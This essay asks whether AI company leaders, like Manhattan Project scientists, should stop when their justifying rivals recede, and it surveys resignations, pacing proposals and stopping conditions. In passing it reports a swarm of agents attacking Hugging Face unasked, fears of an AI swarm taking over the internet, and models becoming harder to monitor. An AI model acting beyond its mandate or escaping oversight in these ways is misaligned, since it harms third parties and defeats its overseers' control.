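A reason that planners have held for years can still be new to the scientists working on a programme, as the atomic bomb shows. Planners had talked about using the bomb on Japan since 1943. But Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never thought of using it against Japan, and never worried that the Japanese would have one. They knew about the war in the Pacific, but the idea that the bomb was for ending it was largely new to them in 1945. Secret minutes can prove that officials did not invent a reason afterwards, but people who don't know the reason have no chance to object to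 it or leave. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known about these discussions, but there is no way to tell.

One way to test a reason for continuing a programme is to ask whether it would have justified starting one, which is a version of Fabre's test for continuing a war with a smaller aim. The war with Japan passes fairly well, at least for Conant, who was thinking of the bomb's military value from the beginning. But without the fear of Germany, Roosevelt might never have given the project such a high priority. The argument that the programme must continue to justify the money already spent fails the test, because no money has been spent before a programme starts.

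The reasons that replaced the German threat got less scrutiny. The United States had sent a scientific mission across Europe to check on the German programme. Military planners also studied an invasion of Japan at length, but the Interim Committee and its scientific panel considered a demonstration of the bomb for only a few weeks. Meanwhile, as Makhijani notes, Japanese diplomats were quietly exploring a face-saving way to surrender. The reason involving the Soviet Union got even less scrutiny. Bohr wanted to tell other countries about the bomb to prepare for international control of it. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea and asked for enquiries into his activities.

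A change of plan is hard to fake because carrying it out takes work and resources. To deter Germany, the Allies would have needed a working bomb that Germany knew about. To use the bomb on Japan, they needed long-range planes, trained crews and a list of targets, and the project acquired all of these. This is good evidence that the planners meant what they said about Japan. The scientists' work sped up but otherwise hardly changed.

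A good reason for a programme can stop applying when circumstances change in ways people could not foresee. Failing to examine the reason is harder to excuse, because people can do that at any time.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. He said earlier governments had wanted a small deterrent because of Soviet ambitions in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola. South Africa was also so isolated that it could not expect outside help if attacked.

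In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and less than a year later the Berlin Wall fell. De Klerk took office in 1989, and in February 1990 he ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled. In July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to have such weapons.

South Africa's government had another reason to give up its bombs besides the receding threat. It wanted to end the country's isolation, and secret bombs made that harder. In the 1993 speech, de Klerk called the deterrent an obstacle to the country's foreign relations as well as superfluous. If only the threat had changed, this would be an almost perfect example of a government ending a programme because its own justification had gone.

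A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to pass nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), which had friendly relations with Cuba and Libya. The dates fit this explanation, since de Klerk ordered the dismantling in the same month that he lifted the ban on the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. His officials also destroyed the design documents before he told the public about the programme. But South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, under international inspection, and the ANC government inherited it.

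All of these changed within about two years, so we can't tell from this case which was decisive. Disarmament probably became possible because the threat eased, and attractive because South Africa hoped to end its isolation and a change of government was approaching. In 1945 the American government had no such encouragement to stop. The South African bombs also had a narrow purpose. The government meant to reveal them in a crisis, mainly to bring Western powers in on its side. Without such a crisis, it is hard to think of another use for them, whereas the American bomb had several.

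### Whose hands AI companies have feared

The threat that AI leaders emphasise has also changed, and the first was Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes how much the founders feared DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought in 2014. Musk said DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

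In February 2016 Musk thought that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Using that rule to estimate a threat, rather than as a precaution, repeats the mistake behind the missile gap.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were afraid of one another. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that he had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as broadly capable as people. They told him the control he wanted over OpenAI could make him the dictator. Musk left the board in 2018 and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

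Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said they had realised how important the technology would be and did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building it well. He also said that Anthropic had held back its first model for about six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to start a race. In 2015, Altman did not want Google to get there first, but by 2023 Google was among the companies that had put billions into Anthropic (Fortune, 2023).

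The AI race has gained competitors, unlike the race to build the atomic bomb, which Germany dropped out of. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google, and Anthropic's founders started it because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders.

Authoritarian states are prominent in more recent statements. Amodei told the CFR audience that until recently only American companies had been able to produce frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had changed that, which worried him. He thought that whoever dominated AI would dominate everywhere, militarily and economically. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic likewise argued in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in developing AI.

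### OpenAI's argument about computing power

OpenAI has also given a reason for moving early that did not depend on a rival. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman argued that it would be safer for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If developers waited, unused computing power would accumulate, which researchers call a compute overhang. Whoever started later could use it all at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt.

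Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. Developers who use it as it arrives take one doubling at a time, while those who wait three years and then use it all make a single eightfold jump. The argument is reasonable as long as growth in computing power does not depend on the developers.

OpenAI then set out to increase that growth. Early in 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. They justified the plan by citing American leadership, jobs and national security, and did not mention the danger of a sudden jump.

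As the company could answer, it leaves no chips unused while it keeps going, because it puts them to work as soon as it gets them. But if its investment makes computing power quadruple every year instead of doubling, a three-year pause would end with a 64-fold jump. A bigger build-up therefore makes it more dangerous to pause and resume. After the build-up, Altman's argument for starting early is a better argument for never stopping.

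Altman's 2023 argument about an overhang fits poorly with OpenAI's later plan. A company that feared an overhang would at least hesitate to finance a faster build-up of chips, but OpenAI did the opposite. This doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. He may have changed his mind, or decided that competition mattered more. But the 2023 argument would need substantial revision to justify the later plan.

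### Did the threats replace one another or add up?

The companies answer the charge of rationale substitution by saying that new threats joined the old ones. Amodei's recent writing supports this, since he still fears rival companies as well as China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a list of dangers in which he ranks authoritarian governments, above all China's, ahead of AI companies, and admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to call such companies a danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

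This answer is mostly right about the sequence. Google was still part of the argument when China was added, and Amodei told the CFR audience that he had supported export controls on chips for several years before DeepSeek's success. He also wants the controls tightened, as someone worried about China would, so his plan at least partly fits his reason.

The worry about China is weaker as a reason for having started Anthropic. Amodei says no Chinese company was at the frontier when he founded it. A founder could have expected one to get there eventually, but the worry Amodei describes from that time was about OpenAI. This doesn't settle whether the worry about China is well founded now.

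OpenAI has also moved away from its original reason for existing. Its founders wanted to spread AI technology widely so that no single company would control it. As early as January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. There were respectable safety reasons for this, since a dangerous system is more dangerous if everyone has a copy. But a company that keeps its best models to itself does little to prevent the concentration of power, and it needs another argument for why its own power is acceptable.

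Even if the threats do add up, having several makes the justification harder to end. Rotblat worked on the bomb because of Germany, so one piece of news was enough to end his justification. A company that cites Google, OpenAI and China can lose any one of these reasons and carry on with the other two. If each reason is sufficient by itself, the justification fails only when all three are gone, which may never happen.

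If AI companies in general belong on the list of dangers, then Anthropic's own work carries more risk, a point the worse-hands argument tends to obscure. In the simple model, this raises c, the expected harm of continuing. Amodei accepts part of this and calls for outside checks on companies, including his own.

### The "Race to the Top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy means showing that responsible practices are possible and making other companies want to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

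This justification differs from the worse-hands argument. It would fail if competitors stopped copying Anthropic's safety practices, or if they copied its speed more than its caution. News about China would not affect it directly.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and encouraging others to do both. Amodei does not put it that way. But if the strategy works from behind, he needs to explain why the extra influence of leading outweighs the acceleration. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is relevant evidence, though the company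 is judging its own record.

The same essay gives separate reasons for not stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits will be great, and Amodei believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on a rival. On his blog, Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and guesses that he would not. If that guess is right, rivalry with China affects how fast Anthropic thinks it should go, but the end of that rivalry would not be enough to make it stop.

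## Does the example of a scientist who left apply to people who run companies?

Rotblat could withdraw only his own work from the bomb project, whereas Dario Amodei or Sam Altman could order a whole company to stop training a model. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner compares today's AI engineers with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who he says felt powerless to limit what they were making. The comparison suits a researcher at Anthropic fairly well, but not its chief executive. F. W. de Klerk is a closer match for a chief executive, because he had the power to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme and did so.

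### The power to halt a programme

A leader's greater power strengthens the duty to stop. If the work is no longer justified, someone who can end it will prevent far more harm than someone who can only leave. A leader also can't use Weisskopf's defence that other people decide how to apply the science, because the leader is one of those people.

The power also changes what the duty requires. If Oppenheimer had wanted to stop the bomb, resigning would have been a poor way to do it, since Groves would have appointed someone else. A leader whose justification has failed should first use the job to halt the work, or at least its most dangerous part. Similarly, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the company should refuse to do recursive self-improvement, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Only the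 people who run Anthropic can make that decision.

The people who run companies have limited power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The episode shows how suddenly a board can remove a chief executive, though not what would happen to one who tried to halt work, since Altman had not. A leader who expects to lose the job a week after calling a halt can count on only a week's delay, although a public explanation might persuade others to continue the halt.

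### Many rivals and no end date

Rotblat feared one state in one war, but an AI company has several rivals, and no surrender will end the competition. Suppose it has five rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of building some dangerous system before the company does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one rival gives up, the chance falls only to about 34%. News like Chadwick's would therefore make little difference to p, the chance that a rival gets there first.

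Having many rivals weakens the duty to stop on hearing good news about one of them, because no single piece of news may be good enough. But it also weakens the case for continuing. In 1939 Rotblat thought that deterring Hitler would deal with the whole danger. A company that stays ahead of OpenAI still has Google and the Chinese companies behind it, so its work may prevent less of the harm it fears. And if the rivalry has no natural end, the company needs another condition for stopping, most obviously that its own systems have become too dangerous.

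Companies can also negotiate with their rivals, while the Allies could hardly have negotiated a research pause with Hitler. A leader who cites rivals to justify dangerous work should find out, as far as competition law allows, whether they would slow down too, because the work is unnecessary if an agreement would do as well. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, thinks the company has not tried hard enough. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on his open letter, says he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

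### Secrecy and shareholders

Security officers forbade Rotblat to explain why he was leaving. An AI leader who halts a project can publish the reason, and employees, governments and rivals can act on it. This makes stopping more useful and so strengthens the duty to stop. Because people in the AI industry can explain why they leave, its leaders now also lack an excuse that Robert Wilson had, since he could truthfully say that he knew of nobody who had left Los Alamos over the bomb.

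AI leaders also answer to investors, which Rotblat never had to do. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in what The Week's *Anthropic* calls the largest initial public offering in history. The article reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, and quotes Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who doubts that Anthropic can reconcile its mission with the market's demands. She says that after Facebook went public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about connecting people while the company found harmful new ways to keep them scrolling.

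Shareholders make it harder for a leader to stop, but they don't make the work safer. Their losses matter, but far less than the risk of human extinction that several of these leaders have acknowledged. Having shareholders mainly affects when a leader should speak, because people who buy shares in a company that might halt its main product ought to know beforehand what would make it do so. Companies therefore have a stronger duty than Rotblat had to name their stopping conditions in advance.

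### "If I stop, someone else will do it"

According to the replaceability argument, stopping makes no difference because somebody else will do the same work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have.

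The argument is nearly right about the delay when one employee leaves. If that employee does a share s of a project's work, and a replacement takes T days to become as productive, the project loses about s × T days. The table assumes a company of 5,300 people, the size of Anthropic, all working on one project, and a replacement time of 180 days.

| Who leaves | Share of the work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
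| An average employee | 1 in 5,300 | 49 minutes |
| A researcher who does as much as 20 average employees | 20 in 5,300 | 16 hours |
| A tenth of the staff, all at once | 1 in 10 | 18 days |

The last figure is probably too low, because no company can replace 530 experienced people as quickly as it can replace one. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power this gives employees who act together, though they used it to get their chief executive back. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave.

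Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that a former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher", so his absence probably delayed Anthropic by hours at most. Any larger effect of his resignation came from what he said about it.

Leaving may be right even if it causes no delay. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams objected to the utilitarian view that George should obviously accept, because that view ignores each person's special responsibility for their own actions.

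The argument for staying is stronger for safety researchers than for people who make models more capable. A careful safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less careful, in which case leaving does harm. But an employee who says that anyone could do their job can't also claim to stay because their presence makes a difference. Mint reports that Coxon considered moving to a safety role but decided that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race".

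A leader who halts a company can delay advanced AI much longer than an employee who quits, though the company's lead limits the delay. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and halts for a year. If the rival continues at the same speed, the most advanced AI arrives about four months later than it would have. That is more than 3,000 times the delay from losing an average employee, and governments or safety researchers might use the time well. If the company is in second place, its halt doesn't directly delay the most advanced AI, although it may relieve some pressure on the company in front.

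Leaders therefore argue less that they are replaceable than that whoever overtakes them will be less careful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can then think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

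But what rivals say in public is also evidence about whether they would keep going if one company stopped. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. He may not get his way at OpenAI, and a company might say this while hoping that others slow down first. Still, his statement gives a leader at Anthropic less reason to assume that OpenAI would refuse a joint slowdown.

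### Leaving, or staying to object

Rotblat's departure did not change the bomb project, and his colleagues could not learn from it because they did not know why he left. Scientists who stayed and objected had little more success. Some of them wrote the Franck Report of June 1945, which proposed a demonstration of the bomb, but the proposal failed.

Leo Szilard tried again the following month. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein had urged Roosevelt to act before Germany could build a bomb. Now he and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition to Truman, pointing out that Germany's defeat had ended the danger of a German atomic attack. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly had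 not seen it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later.

The petitioners saw that the original threat had gone, but they asked the government to limit its use of the bomb rather than asking the laboratories to stop work. They also depended on officials such as Groves to deliver their message. But staying kept them in contact with one another, and after the war Chicago scientists helped to win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. Rotblat, who had left alone and in silence, could not have organised anything like that in 1945.

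AI researchers can speak publicly whether they leave or stay. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) concludes that Coxon no longer accepted the race as a reason to keep working, while Hubinger still did.

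A warning like Hubinger's is harder to dismiss than one from someone who has left, because he knows the current work and has no obvious grudge. But some companies may not tolerate such frankness. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said she did not know whether that was why the company fired them, and that its policies protect employees who report safety concerns.

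### What the people who left asked for

Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He wanted developers to hold off building larger systems until they understood whether they could control them. Later that month he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Altman's and Amodei's companies went on to train larger models.

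Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* says he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from speaking out. He risked losing valuable shares by refusing. When the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees then asked the industry to let staff warn the public about risks without fear of punishment. His refusal led to a clear change in OpenAI's policy, but the change required little of the company and did not slow its work.

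Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years. On 8 September 2026 he announced that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". He suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between companies to pace development, or a temporary ban on some capability advances.

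He objected more to the race than to Anthropic's conduct. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he called the company "far and away the most responsible player", compared with OpenAI, and did not think it was cutting corners on safety. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which supports his sincerity. But he kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" in November, and promised to donate their value only after people mocked him for keeping them.

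Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which had before it proposals to reward whistleblowers, require outside checks on some AI systems and perhaps install a "kill switch" (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). Coxon said a kill switch would not be enough without a slowdown. At the same hearing, Dwyer said that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and Hubinger's estimate is far too high by that standard.

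Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, left in late August, before Coxon did, but explained his reasons only on 11 September. He wanted AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, and meet minimum safety standards that outsiders could check. He was moving to METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. Rai (2026) notes in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that OpenAI had called for mandatory incident reporting and independent assessments two days before Benton's post. Benton therefore can't take credit for OpenAI's support for some of what he wanted.

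### The employees who stayed

In July 2026, before any of that year's departures described here, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July, 1,171 people had signed it. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. They did not ask any company to stop, or to slow down yet.

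The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so this was not simply workers petitioning their bosses. Szilard had to rely on Groves to pass on his petition, but Amodei could have started designing a pacing arrangement the next day. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on the statement that he would like companies to begin voluntarily, before the government got involved.

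Getting the government involved proved difficult. Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that by mid-September President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Dugan says in his October report that the United States had brushed aside calls for global governance. A company that makes slowing down depend on government action must now decide what to do if the government doesn't act.

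### Did anyone leave because a threat had receded?

None of these people said they left because a rival had dropped out. Hinton was alarmed by how fast the technology was improving, and Kokotajlo had lost faith in his own company's leaders. Benton thought that competition made every frontier company invest too little in safety. Axios reports that Coxon finally decided to leave because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win continued. These are mostly reasons to think that c, the expected harm of the work, had risen. Coxon and Benton left partly because of the race, which AI leaders cite as a reason to continue.

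Coxon questioned how serious the threat from rivals was. He told Axios there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. But he did not claim either had stopped being a competitor.

Zarkesh's case is the closest to Rotblat's. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off with the company in it. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually thought it desirable to push forward. He came to worry that employees who believe their company is the most responsible find it easier to compromise on safety to keep it ahead.

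He also changed his mind about the rival, OpenAI. IT之家 reports that he had been afraid of it because he thought it acted rashly and took some risks too lightly, but now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. In the simple model, this lowers L, the extra harm if a rival wins, but not p, since OpenAI is as close to the frontier as before. He seems to have revised his view of Altman largely after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, so the change may not explain why he resigned.

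No major rival had dropped out by the time these people left, so we can't tell from their resignations whether AI researchers would act as Rotblat did if they learned, as he did from Chadwick, that a rival had given up.

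## What conditions for slowing down or stopping have AI leaders stated?

The heads of the largest AI companies have said publicly when they would slow down or stop, mostly between July and November 2026. A company can set three kinds of condition: it will slow down if its rivals agree to do the same, stop if the danger of its systems exceeds its safeguards, or stop if the rival it fears is no longer a threat. The last was Rotblat's condition. OpenAI came close to it once, in 2018, but no leader seems to have said that his company would stop if the rivals he names fell behind.

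### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. An unofficial online copy of the charter, *mission culture values*, includes the trigger OpenAI had in mind, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

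This promise is a proper stopping condition, with an event, a probability and a period. In the simple model it concerns L, the extra harm if a rival wins. If the leading project is as careful as OpenAI, L is small and OpenAI has little reason to beat it. Keeping the promise would end the race, but OpenAI's staff would go on building AGI alongside their former competitor.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise. OpenAI's *Our principles* sets out a looser expectation that the company will at times work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. OpenAI's conduct doesn't suggest that it gives the old promise much weight. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and Coxon called Anthropic the most responsible player, but OpenAI has kept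 competing with it. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not ahead, or not close enough to AGI, and the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge both.

The 2018 promise, under which OpenAI would have put its own resources behind the likely winner, also fits badly with what the company now says it wants. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner.

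### Slowing down by agreement

OpenAI's leaders suggested a collective limit on the speed of AI progress more than three years before the idea became popular. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, with an international body to back the agreement. But Altman rejected that spring's best-known proposal, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Inc. Russia, he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

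By July 2026 Altman had said on a podcast that AI progress might have to slow so that society could prepare. The same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. In early September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might adjust its pace, "possibly" together with other laboratories, though he admitted some might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) relays that account from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources.

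A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

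Anthropic would take the first step of Amodei's plan, admitting outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the essay's four possible levels of agreement with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that slowing down must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies.

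Amodei's reason for slowing down is the danger, but how much Anthropic slows depends on others. He does not say how much it would slow if nobody joined. Even complete agreement among companies in democracies would not stop the work, because pacing does not mean halting training.

Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but neither man adopted the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company that uses an unreleased model to build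 the next one accelerates just as fast as if it had released the model.

Hassabis supported the essay too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, dissented, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

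Altman had made a similar claim in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, writing that it was not "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever. Amodei's claim is broader because it also covers temporary pauses.

An agreement among rivals would remove the objection that a pause is "infeasible" because they would not join, but not the objection that it is "undesirable" because AI will cure diseases. Amodei's list of possible deals with China suggests that he would consider a full pause in some circumstances, but he doesn't say what they are.

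The parenthesis is about something else. The sentence begins with AI development as a whole, which nobody can stop alone, but ends with what "we" would do, which must mean Anthropic, and Anthropic can stop its own work. The promise has no exception for China. Taken literally, it means that if Anthropic decided safe AI was impossible, it would stop even if an authoritarian state was about to build AI first. In this respect the promise is stronger than anything in the September plan.

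But this condition for stopping is extremely hard to meet. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that building AI safely is possible. It could keep believing this even if every model it trained failed its safety tests, because each failure would show only that one attempt had gone wrong. It could also believe that safe AI is possible in principle but that no company will build it under the pressure of a race, which is roughly what several of the researchers who left seem to fear. Amodei names no test result, incident or date that would change his mind.

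Anthropic would also be the one to judge whether AI can be built safely. Its leaders have spent six years on the view that careful people can make AI safe, and their shares are worth a great deal if that view is right. On thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would find out and stop if it couldn't. The second omission is more serious. Many people have well-founded beliefs that they can't fully defend in an essay, but a promise to stop if a belief changes means little unless something could change it.

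Amodei made this remark in passing, in a parenthesis in an essay about legislation, and Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to levels of capability. The remark is still his most direct statement about stopping altogether.

The same essay implies a second condition that would undercut Anthropic's justification. Amodei says the founders thought a company run on their principles could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. If the company instead increased that risk, it would lose its reason for existing, even if AI could be built safely. Amodei does not promise to stop in that case. Zarkesh left partly because he had lost confidence that Anthropic was reducing the total risk.

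Altman has stated a stricter condition than Amodei's. He told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not train a system if the evidence about it is ambiguous. Under Amodei's condition, Anthropic may continue in that case because it still believes that safety is possible.

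OpenAI does not seem to apply such a strict standard when it releases models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra even though its testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Release is a separate decision from training, but a company that needs a strong case before training a system would presumably want one before selling it.

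### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level, measured by perplexity, until they can monitor them better.

AI language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

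log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The three logarithms add up to −2.77, and dividing by −3 gives a log-perplexity of 0.92. Perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

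Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code. The third column of the table converts them into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
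| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A model that solves open problems in mathematics scores ten percentage points higher than the model behind the first ChatGPT. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. This unpredictability is his best argument for the measure, because a rule that lists dangerous abilities will miss the ones nobody thought of, while a limit on perplexity applies whatever the model can do.

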